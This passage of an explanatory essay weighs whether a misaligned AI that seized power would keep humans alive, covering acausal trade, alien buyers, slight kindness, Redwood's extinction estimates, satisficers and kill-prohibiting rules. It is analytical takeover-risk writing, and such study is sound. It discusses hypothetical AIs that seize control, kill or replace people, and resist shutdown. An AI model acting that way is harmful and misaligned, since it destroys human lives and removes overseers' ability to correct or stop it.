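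But they might lose interest once they were safe. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he worries that after a million years of peace he will feel little urgency about saving people in other worlds. One reader compares this to a child promising to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answers that the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Another reader notes that even a 50% chance of receiving the promised reward could be enough, which is true if the reward is more than twice what the AI would lose.

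Soares suggests that distant benefactors might also find it easier to recreate the dead in simulations of their own than to trade with the AI that killed them. This might comfort someone who thinks a perfect copy of them would be them, but it would give the AI on Earth no reason to spare anyone.

### Aliens as customers

An AI that expected to meet an alien civilisation that cared about humans would have a reason to keep something it could sell to that civilisation. This would be ordinary trade, so it requires no unusual decision theory.

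Aliens who might buy human minds from an AI could be a long way off. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is at least 100 million light years away, since a closer one would probably have reached Earth already. Even if it and our AI both began expanding today at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. Scanned brains would be easier to store for that long than a living population. Soares thinks an AI might make such scans, and that friendly aliens might buy them and give the people a place to live, but this would not stop the AI from killing everyone first.

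Soares withdrew his objection about imaginary AIs but still argued that Matolcsi's plan amounts to the same kind of sale. Aliens powerful enough to simulate Earth could instead reveal themselves, buy the humans from the AI for one star, and give the humans a second star. Describing the plan as a sale makes it easier to ask who else might bid. Some aliens might buy humans out of kindness and others for their own purposes, so Soares expects the result to be strange rather than good.

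Chakrabarti suggests that killing humanity could also damage the AI's reputation. Aliens that had picked up our radio signals might notice that we had disappeared, or that the humans they met were recent copies, and might then refuse to trust the AI. This would give the AI a strong reason to spare us if most powerful civilisations cared how others treated the weak, but Soares doubts that they do. An alien AI that had destroyed its own makers would have little reason to object, and might care more about whether our AI kept agreements with its equals.

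### The cosmic host

In a 2024 draft, Bostrom considers whether some norms might apply across all of reality. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", his term for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, simulators or gods. These beings might influence an AI even in a region they could not reach, because they could reward or penalise it in regions they controlled according to how they expected it to behave in its own region. An AI that understood this would have a selfish reason to follow their norms.

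Bostrom does not claim that these norms would protect a species from the AI it had created. He expects a good "cosmic citizen" to cooperate and to respect the host's interests, but humans are not members of the host. He also raises the possibility that most of its members are AIs whose makers failed to align them. Such a host might be content with an AI that treated its makers the way they had treated theirs.

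According to *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), the idea assumes that advanced civilisations are rational in some recognisable sense, coordinate over vast distances, and have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. It also assumes that some of those preferences give others a reason to comply, and that a superintelligence could discover them. The essay suggests a few norms that many civilisations might share, including concern for every being whose welfare matters and a preference for reversible actions. Either norm would count against exterminating humans, but the essay gives no evidence that anyone follows them.

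The essay also distinguishes acausal trade from looser cooperation without exchange. An AI might reason that minds like its own elsewhere will probably make the same choice it does, so being considerate gives it evidence that they will be considerate too. This reason is stronger the more similar the minds are. It would lead an AI to respect the values of other AIs that think as it does, and would help humans only if enough of those AIs wanted species like ours to survive.

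### Why the estimates differ

Redwood Research estimates that an AI that took over would have about an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance of having a sufficient one. These figures include both any care the AI itself has and any reward from outside, and Redwood does not say how much each contributes. It acknowledges that it is unclear how simulations would work out, and that the AI would have to respond to at least one of these incentives.

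One reader of Redwood's estimates sees at most a 10–15% chance that a superintelligence would have even a small motive to spare other agents. That includes about 1% for preferences the AI picks up in training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches, and 5–10% for trade with aliens, whether ordinary or acausal.

The two sides disagree mainly about how specific the benefactors' concern would have to be. Redwood reasons that sparing humans takes so few resources that a tiny fraction of powerful beings could ensure it with a modest share of theirs. The reader thinks many aliens would have to be kind in an unusual way. They would have to mind that humans in particular were gone, and not feel that a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for it.

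One commenter on Soares's essay accepts that decision theory will not win humanity half the universe, but thinks the essay fails to rule out a share between a millionth and a trillionth. That seems fair, since Soares's arguments are strongest against large rewards and benefactors who share our exact history, and weaker against a very small reward from a wide range of possible benefactors. But an AI would act on that possibility only if it had more reason to expect a reward for sparing people than for removing them. The only evidence on this so far comes from what a few humans say they would do.

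## Would a very small amount of care be enough?

Trade, law and distant benefactors would give an AI outside reasons to spare people. It might also care about them a little for their own sake. Keeping them alive would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of everything it could eventually have, so even extremely weak care could be enough for it to spare them. Christiano and Soares have argued at length about whether an AI would care even that much, and whether such slight care would keep real people alive.

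### A single example of kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts once it is extremely capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano replies in a comment that humanity would give up far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) for many minor goals, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist.

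The two continued the argument in 2023 under another of Soares's posts. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak agents want. People who are kind to cows in this sense want actual cows to get what they want, rather than just liking to have cow-like things in a field. They may kill cows for a substantial gain, but not for a trivial one. Christiano thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to this kind of kindness. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be very confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

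Generalising from one example is risky, especially when the example is oneself. A species that loved art might conclude that its AIs would love art too, but it would have picked that trait only because it had it. Christiano replies that this problem does not apply to kindness, because any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it, even if the species is not kind itself.

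He adds that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove a tiny amount of kindness. An agent that gives away a trillionth of its resources is hardly worse off than one that gives away nothing, so whether it is slightly kind depends mostly on accidents in how its mind formed. A mind with many unrelated preferences is more likely to include a kind one. Developers also train AIs to imitate human writing and to treat people well, so AIs could become kind at least as plausibly as humans did.

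Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness arose in an unusual way. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares traces it to details of our ancestors' surroundings and of their brains, which had slow neurons and limited energy. He argues that different details would probably have produced something that was not nice in any sense that matters to us. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from the online supplement to their book, compares an AI without human traits such as kindness to a submarine, which moves through water well without swimming.

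Yudkowsky's list of the causes of human kindness includes the need to trade favours, the habit of understanding others through empathy, and religion. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness more likely in other minds, not less. Whether it does depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has an even chance of affecting a given mind. If any one of them is enough to produce a trace of kindness, about 999 minds in a thousand will have some, but if all ten are necessary, only about one in a thousand will.

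Christiano assumes something closer to the first case. This assumption is more plausible for a trace of kindness than for strong and reliable concern, and most humans have at least a trace despite very different religions and cultures. But all humans have the same kind of brain, so comparing them cannot show whether kindness requires that kind of brain.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever enough to replace kindness with calculation, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Training that often penalised kindness could eventually remove it. Competition between AIs might have the same effect if the kinder ones gave up resources before the competition ended. A patient AI could avoid this by waiting until it had won before acting kindly, although the people it cared about might be dead by then.

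### Help that people would not want

Soares accepted that existing humans might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. He called this "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" implied too much. But he doubted that an AI would find the right way. It might grant people's wishes, and all but the most careful people would wish for something that ruined them. It would also have to decide what satisfying a baby's preferences means, and whether that includes letting the baby grow up.

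He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If we met a young alien species, he expects that we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could use the money to help them become creatures that understood friendship. Even when helping someone in a particular way takes very few resources, the helper may prefer to use them in a slightly different way.

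Christiano replied that most people would ask the aliens, and would try something else if the aliens hated the proposal. He said we could know that they did not want to die without a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant pointed out that a helper who was afraid of doing harm could leave the aliens alone. Soares remained sceptical, but he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

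Soares and Yudkowsky give a longer list of possible failures in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, steer people's development towards its own strange tastes, or upload everyone to a computer where the first person to master the system became a permanent dictator.

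The list is a good reason to doubt that slight care would give people a future they wanted. It is a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people survive in some form in five of the seven examples.

A better argument for expecting extinction is that an agent's preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature may also want to rid it of the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them, perhaps so much that nobody would regard the results as the same people. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI with many human values is different from one that gives all of them a little weight. An AI with every human value except a taste for novelty might repeat the same perfect day for ever.

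Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, thinks an AI might begin with a recognisable concern for others and lose it by thinking harder. People once cared about the wishes of gods, and most who stopped did so because they came to think that "god" did not describe anything real, not because they decided to be crueller. A superintelligence might come to regard "the preferences of existing weak agents" as an equally confused idea.

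One participant answered that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself if it could foresee that the result would horrify it. This would not protect it from changes it could not foresee. But one weakness of Habryka's comparison is that people stopped caring about the gods because there were no gods to object, whereas humans would still exist and could tell the AI that they wanted to live.

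### How people have treated wild animals

Christiano's claim about human generosity is easy to check roughly. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), the world put $220 billion into protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature in 2023. The shares of world output below are calculated from the report's statement that $571 billion equals 0.5% of world output.

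| Use of money | Amount per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's trillionth | About $100 | 0.0000000001% |
| A millionth | About $100 million | 0.0001% |
| Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes | $82 billion | 0.07% |
| All finance for nature | $220 billion | 0.2% |
| Finance for activities that damage nature | $7.3 trillion | 6% |

Much of the money for nature pays for things people want for themselves, such as clean water and productive soil. But even if only 1% of the $82 billion came from concern for animals, that would be about seven times a millionth of world output, so Christiano's figure looks safe. The last row includes subsidies for fossil fuels and loans to heavy industry. Most of the people who provide this money don't want to hurt animals, but they do so while pursuing other goals.

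Wild animals have fared badly under this mixture of slight concern and much larger competing interests. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s. The Weizmann Institute, where the lead researchers work, puts the present total at 60 million tonnes, a fall of about 70%. The early numbers rely on limited data. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), wild species now make up only 5% of the weight of all mammals, while humans make up 36% and livestock and pets 59%. Cattle have multiplied because people eat them, so their growth in numbers is little evidence of kindness.

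The total weight of marine mammals fell by about 70%, but only about 2% of their species have died out. If an AI treated people the same way, most people would die, though humanity would survive. Conservationists largely focus on species and landscapes, and often accept the deaths of individual animals if the population is safe. An AI with the same kind of concern might be satisfied with a few thousand people in a reserve.

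However, people would have had to give up a great deal to leave wild animals undisturbed, since farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land. An AI that spared humans would probably give up less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so concern as weak as ours for wild animals might be enough. Whales are a closer comparison. People killed them in huge numbers while whale oil lit homes and greased machines. Countries agreed to stop commercial whaling in the 1980s, when other products had replaced most of what whales supplied, and several species have since recovered. Public concern for whales had grown by then, but people also had much less to give up by protecting them.

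### When a tiny weight is enough

The same comparison can be put in symbols. In the earlier notation, an agent removes others when *c*, its net gain from doing so, is greater than *w*, the weight it gives to their survival. For a very small weight, write ε in place of *w*. The agent then spares people if:

ε > *c*

If a patient AI's only reason to remove people is to avoid a month's delay, *c* is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. A weight of one billionth is more than enough, but one trillionth is too small by a factor of 17. Christiano thinks an AI with a weight of one trillionth might keep only brain scans, but that at one billionth humans would not have to die.

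These fractions are easy to misunderstand because ε is a share of everything the AI could ever have. One reader of Redwood Research's estimates imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it uses as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader gives it as an example of an AI that would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

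An AI that cared very slightly about humanity would not slow down for long to preserve it. With 10²¹ stars within reach, a month's delay would lose the AI about 17 billion of them. If it valued humanity at eight million stars, a fraction ε = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total, it would wait only about 20 minutes.

So it matters whether an AI's care grows with its wealth. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity gives more after a pay rise, while someone who gives $10 a month does not. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's estimates, says he means the first kind when he talks about slight caring, so the AI would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how vast they were. He thinks this is a natural way to care. One critic replied that this kind of care fits some common human behaviour, and minds pictured as a collection of competing parts, better than it fits an AI trained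 with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for successful behaviour.

### Care that gives people nothing

A fixed bonus for survival is only one form that care could take. Suppose instead that an AI values human-like beings in proportion to the matter it devotes to them. Each unit of matter is worth *k* if it supports such beings and 1 in the AI's best alternative use. If it gives them a share *x* of its resources, then:

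U = (1 − *x*) + *kx* = 1 − (1 − *k*)*x*

When *k* is below 1, even at 0.999, every unit the AI gives to people lowers its utility, so it does best by giving them nothing. An AI could rank human flourishing as the second-best thing in the universe and still devote nothing to it. If *k* were above 1, the AI would devote everything to human-like beings, but it would probably replace existing people with whichever beings it valued most per kilogram.

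Diminishing returns would change this. Suppose the AI values each extra unit less the more it already has, so that it maximises (1 − ε) ln(1 − *x*) + ε ln *x*. The slope is −(1 − ε)/(1 − *x*) + ε/*x*, which is zero when *x* = ε, so the AI gives people a share of ε.

| How the AI cares | What people get when the weight is a billionth |
|---|---|
| A fixed bonus if existing people survive | Enough to stay alive, provided that ε is greater than *c* |
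| A value per unit of matter, lower than its best alternative | Nothing |
| Diminishing returns on every goal | A billionth of everything, or about a trillion stars |

We cannot predict what an AI would do just from how much it cares. In the 2023 exchange, Habryka said that on reflection he might give no special weight to the beings who were alive in 2022. Christiano compared this view to utilitarianism, because it is impartial between people who exist and people who could exist. He does not think most humans would adopt it even after long reflection. Greenblatt similarly says that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

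A fixed bonus can also fail if something other than living people can earn it. Suppose the AI could make a substitute, such as a simulation of edited humans, that satisfied its preference to a degree *q*, where 1 means as well as the real people would. Let *c*′ be what it would lose by making the substitute. Sparing people is worth ε − *c* to the AI, and making the substitute is worth ε*q* − *c*′. It keeps the real people only if it also prefers that to the substitute:

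ε(1 − *q*) > *c* − *c*′

With an ε of one billionth, a month's delay for living people and a loss of one trillionth for the simulation, the AI spares people only if *q* is below about 98%. An AI that cares about what people want would easily meet this condition, because most people would object to being replaced. But if the AI liked its edited humans at least as much as the originals, it would spare no one, whatever the value of ε. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares is about *q*. Christiano thinks that anyone who cares about others in a normal way will notice that they object. Soares thinks there are many ways to care, and that in most of them an AI could find something it would rather have than us.

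### An estimate in steps

In 2025 Greenblatt estimated for Redwood how likely these possibilities are, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other or never act on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough.

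He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand. A large motive would probably overcome these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's chances of surviving a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

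| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Share of people killed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Redwood rounds to 25%. When it also counts deaths in the worlds where humanity survives, it expects about half of all people to die.

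Humans appear so often in training data that an AI might acquire odd preferences about them, but Redwood thinks the AI would probably come to prefer something less specific if it reflected on its goals. Even a strong wish to preserve people might not prevent deaths during the takeover. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's population. Critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule over, which an AI would not need. Greenblatt replies that rulers who live off oil or minerals do not need many citizens either.

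The estimate depends almost entirely on whether AIs have a motive to keep people alive. Redwood expects everyone to die if AIs hold effectively all power and have no such motive, so its chance of extinction from industrial growth is about the same as its chance that the motive is absent, 15%. In a later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself be slightly kind at roughly 50%, and he thought trade was more important. Someone who accepted the rest of his reasoning but did not believe in rewards from aliens or other worlds would therefore expect industrial growth to cause extinction after about half of takeovers.

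The reader who imagined an AI counting deaths and stars would expect extinction far more often. This reader saw at most a 10–15% chance of any motive to spare people, with only about 1% coming from training. The reader argues that developers could give an AI lasting care for people only if most of their alignment work succeeded, in which case the AI probably would not take over. In this reader's view, an AI that did take over with some human-related goal would be more likely to fill the world with crude simulated humans shouting praise.

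Learning that an AI has taken over should lower confidence that it cares about people, but not necessarily to 1%. Taking over requires only that the AI wants something else more than it wants to respect human control. Many conquerors in history seized power and still preferred not to kill everyone.

Each of these numbers is one person's judgment of how persuasive a set of arguments is, since nobody has observed a takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he has changed his estimates. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%. His 2025 estimate for extinction alone is higher, at 25%.

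### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin (2026) objects that Redwood's estimate gives too much weight to outcomes in which an AI kills a large part of humanity and spares the rest. He expects either few people or almost everyone to die. He argues that people who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to hold out against a threat until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they have more patients than they can treat.

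He compares the outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. Most climates that suited its machines, for instance, would kill all unprotected humans. He also doubts the calculations' assumption that a rogue AI would weigh its gains and losses calmly.

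| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

Unlike Redwood's figures, these do not assume a takeover. If one happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. The table gives this figure if every takeover kills more than 1% of people and takeovers in the middle row kill half of humanity on average. The first two rows then cover all the takeovers, and (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. On this reading, the 63% consists of worlds in which AI never takes over, and about 78% of takeovers end in near-total death, the only large cluster in Levin's forecast for takeovers.

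His argument about resistance is strongest if people can still fight when the damage becomes obvious. A superintelligence with effectively all power could disarm them first, and one that cared slightly about them would have a reason to do so. The airliner comparison also leaves out that an AI, unlike a crash, could choose to save people. It could move a thousand people, or a billion, into shelters. How many it saved would depend on what it wanted to preserve and how long it was willing to wait.

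Humans have eliminated most of the total weight of wild mammals but left most of their species alive, which is a counterexample to the idea that a much stronger species rarely stops partway. That outcome may not be stable, since the total weight has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years, according to Our World in Data. But it has lasted long enough for people to begin protecting some of the remaining animals. Levin's view is more convincing if an AI expands so quickly that it goes from harmless to lethal within a few months, because slight care would then have to be part of its plans from the start.

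## Would an agent with limited goals stop before taking everything?

An AI that wants as many paperclips or stars as possible always has a use for more matter and energy. The extinction argument assumes open-ended goals like this. But people mostly give AI systems jobs that end, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem. An AI that could fully achieve its goal, or that accepted any result that was good enough, might have no use for most of Earth.

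### Counting a thousand paperclips

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that a limited goal would keep an AI from taking everything. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make exactly 1,000 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected utility equals its probability of success. After making the paperclips and counting them, it is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, but it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. If a second check would find and correct nine-tenths of such errors, the probability would rise to 99.99%, and the AI would check because it has no other goal that checking would interfere with.

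Each further check adds less to the AI's confidence, but it always adds something because the AI is never completely certain. When recounting stops helping, the AI might build better sensors, and then computers to look for flaws in its own reasoning. If it were indifferent to people, it would use up the whole planet for a tiny increase in confidence.

A satisficer accepts any outcome that meets a set threshold rather than seeking the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. The table compares an optimiser with a satisficer whose threshold is a 99% chance of success.

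| Plan | Chance of exactly 1,000 paperclips | Optimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a batch without counting | 90% | Rejects | Rejects |
| Count once and stop | 99.9% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Check six more times and stop | 99.9999999% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Turn Earth into checking equipment | Slightly higher | Chooses | Accepts |

The satisficer has no reason either to continue or to stop after the first count, so its behavior depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If it considers simple plans first and takes the first one that passes, people are probably safe. If it picks at random from a huge list, it might pick one of the many plans that could kill everyone. And if the threshold is very demanding, perhaps only drastic plans will pass.

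Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a safer way to choose actions in 2016. Her "quantilizer" starts with the actions a person might take, each with its usual probability, and chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of them. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person. If a person would do something catastrophic once in ten billion tries, the quantilizer would do it at most once in 100 million. But it will rarely achieve anything that people could not.

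A limited goal also makes an optimiser easier to restrain. After the six extra checks, the AI has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure left to remove, so *c*, its net gain from removing people, is at most a billionth. Three more checks would lower that limit to a trillionth. If the AI gave any weight to people's survival, enough harmless checking could make *c* smaller than that weight. This works only if harmless checks keep reducing the doubt, and they might not if the AI suspected a fault in its own mind. If the AI gave people no weight, it would still take the planet to remove the last trillionth of doubt, unless doing so was more likely to damage the paperclips than to reveal a mistake.

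### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known example of a dangerous finite goal is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, with suggesting that a machine built to solve it might take over Earth's resources to make more powerful supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" began with him. Minsky found such stories hard to take seriously because he expected people to test AI thoroughly before using it. In Bostrom's version, described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter devoted to computing.

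On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge writes in the announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he guided the early work but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

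In Minsky's story, the machine takes over Earth because the problem is too hard for the computers it has. People and an AI actually solved it with existing computers, so a problem can go unsolved by mathematicians for more than 160 years and still need far less than a planet's resources.

Other finite goals might require far more. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Storing the best move for each position, using a thousand atoms per move, would take about as many atoms as a large part of Earth's crust contains. An AI with this goal could stop when it had finished, but people might not survive the process.

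The proof is also weak evidence about whether an agent would keep checking its work forever. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. If two independent checkers each missed an error once in a thousand times, both would miss it only once in a million. The Lean communities ran several checkers and then declared full confidence. They could have kept checking, but they had other things to do. An optimiser that wanted only a correct proof would have nothing else to do, and Claude was not an optimiser of that kind with effectively all power.

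Even if an AI has a goal it can finish, its users may keep asking for more, as they did in this case. Alpöge and Claude extended the method to a broader conjecture, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

### Limits of space, time and patience

A goal that concerns only one place does not limit where an AI gets its resources. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about its home planet but still has reason to gather resources from throughout the universe.

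Deadlines are a more promising limit. If the AI must have 1,000 paperclips by noon, it gains nothing by checking them afterwards, because it can no longer correct a mistake. Before noon, it can use only what it can reach in time. An AI with one workshop could not strip the planet in an hour, though one that already controlled the world's industry could do much more damage. Either AI would also be indifferent to what happened after noon, so it might leave machines running that later ruined the climate.

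Whether an agent with a limited goal would stop can depend on how the goal is worded. Gallow's AI, whose goal is to deliver milk "as soon as possible", has no time to gather resources first. But after delivering the milk, it could still be unsure that it had. If it had not, delivering it late would be better than never, so it would have a reason to keep checking. An order to deliver the milk within ten minutes would not have this problem.

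Strong discounting works like a gradual deadline. If an AI values each day half as much as the day before, a result a month away is worth about a billionth of the same result today, so the AI has almost no reason to build an industry that would take months to produce anything. But impatience also makes it lose more by waiting for people to reach safety. An AI that was already powerful might seize the nearest resources, including farmland and the electricity supply.

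Training might produce limited goals by accident. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended motivations could take little to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from the program that grades its work, and developers could give it one. The essay recommends considering this if the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously and the arrangement doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. Giving the AI its score could remove a motive for conflict if the score is all it wants. If it also wants to be as certain as possible of keeping the score, it has the same reason as the paperclip counter to keep acquiring resources.

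### Rules that no gain can outweigh

An AI that prefers people to survive could kill them if it gained enough by doing so, unless it also follows a rule that excludes killing from the options it considers, regardless of the gain.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies largely on motivations of this kind. He accepts that if an AI's long-term goals were even slightly wrong and it pursued them extremely hard, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. But he thinks developers can avoid building AIs that depend on such goals. They can aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, and an AI could do both for reasons that would seem strange to us. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition systems, some of which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

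This works only if the rule covers everything that matters. An AI forbidden to kill might still block the Sun with solar collectors and let people freeze. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a rule forbids the best way to achieve an AI's long-term goal, the AI looks for the next best way, which may be almost as harmful.

One reader of *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disrupting the world. The reader argues that an AI able to understand the first part of the order could understand the rest. That seems right, but developers would still have to make the AI care about the whole order, and training it to produce paperclips might not make it care about leaving the world alone.

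A rule against killing people would also have to allow some risk. Almost anything a powerful AI does has some chance of killing someone, so a rule that allowed no risk would stop it from acting. Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone. After about 700 acts at that limit, there would be a 50% chance that at least one had been fatal. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but only if the AI estimated the total honestly.

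Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next generation safe. If AIs are smarter than humans and have strange motivations, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to reject power over us. Still, unlike deterrence or trade, a reliable rule could keep protecting people after they had lost all their power and economic value.

### Must a capable agent be a maximiser?

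Satisficers and rule-followers might be unstable if every sufficiently capable agent had to maximise expected utility. Omohundro expected capable agents to maximise it because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, like a traveller who drives in circles between three cities because he always prefers the next one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows agents must maximise expected utility to avoid a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose an agent has no preference between a piano and a violin, and still has none if someone adds $1 to the piano. It might swap the piano and the dollar for the violin, then swap the violin for the piano alone, and end up $1 worse off. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, even though no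 single utility function describes its preferences. Thornley has since proposed giving AIs a similar lack of preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later, so that they don't resist shutdown.

Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* also rejects the argument that an advanced AI must act as though it maximises expected utility because it would otherwise be open to exploitation. Both philosophers show that intelligence alone does not settle whether a superintelligence would be a maximiser.

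In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that perfect maximisation needs more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real agent falls short of it. She describes a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A simple thermostat turns on the heating, a cleverer one also controls the windows, and a machine close to a true maximiser might fund research and build a mining empire. Many useful systems could be closer to the simple thermostat, pushing towards an outcome without looking for new ways to achieve it.

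A system that tries to correct its own inconsistencies may not become a maximiser either. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, now with bananas ranked above oranges. She suspects that most such corrections would make a system more consistent, but says she does not know.

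An agent can maximise expected utility perfectly and still have limited goals. An AI that assigns a utility of 1 to having 1,000 paperclips at noon, and 0 to everything else, is as much an expected utility maximiser as one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Maximising expected utility requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, but does not determine how much the agent wants.

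### Would a lazy AI build an ambitious one?

Yudkowsky expects limited systems to give way to unlimited ones for two reasons. The first is that a satisficer may build a maximiser, because that could be an easy way to reach its threshold. He compares this to a very lazy person who can make hard-working genies.

This shows that a satisficer might build a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. Counting the paperclips once and stopping also meets the threshold, usually with less work. The risk grows with repeated decisions, because a maximiser that replaced the satisficer would have no reason to change back. If the chance of replacement were one in 10,000 at each decision, the chance of it happening within 10,000 decisions would be 63%. A satisficer that made a few paperclips and shut down would therefore be much safer than one that ran the world economy for a century. Developers could forbid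 a satisficer to build unrestricted successors, but its safety would then depend on that rule as well as the threshold.

Yudkowsky adds that training is unlikely to limit all of an AI's goals. He thinks a utility function that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with extra machinery to restrict it to a certain place, time or amount of effort. If training gives an AI a hundred goals, at least one will probably be open-ended, and that is enough to make the AI seek more energy.

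How likely this is depends on whether the limits on different goals arise separately. If each of the hundred goals independently had a 95% chance of being limited, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all of them were. But a single feature of training, such as constant practice on short tasks, might limit them all. An open-ended goal with a tiny weight would also be easy to outweigh. If it made up a millionth of what the AI valued, *c* would be a million times smaller, so even extremely slight care for people could protect them, though a strictly indifferent AI would lack even that.

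### Would developers settle for a lazy AI?

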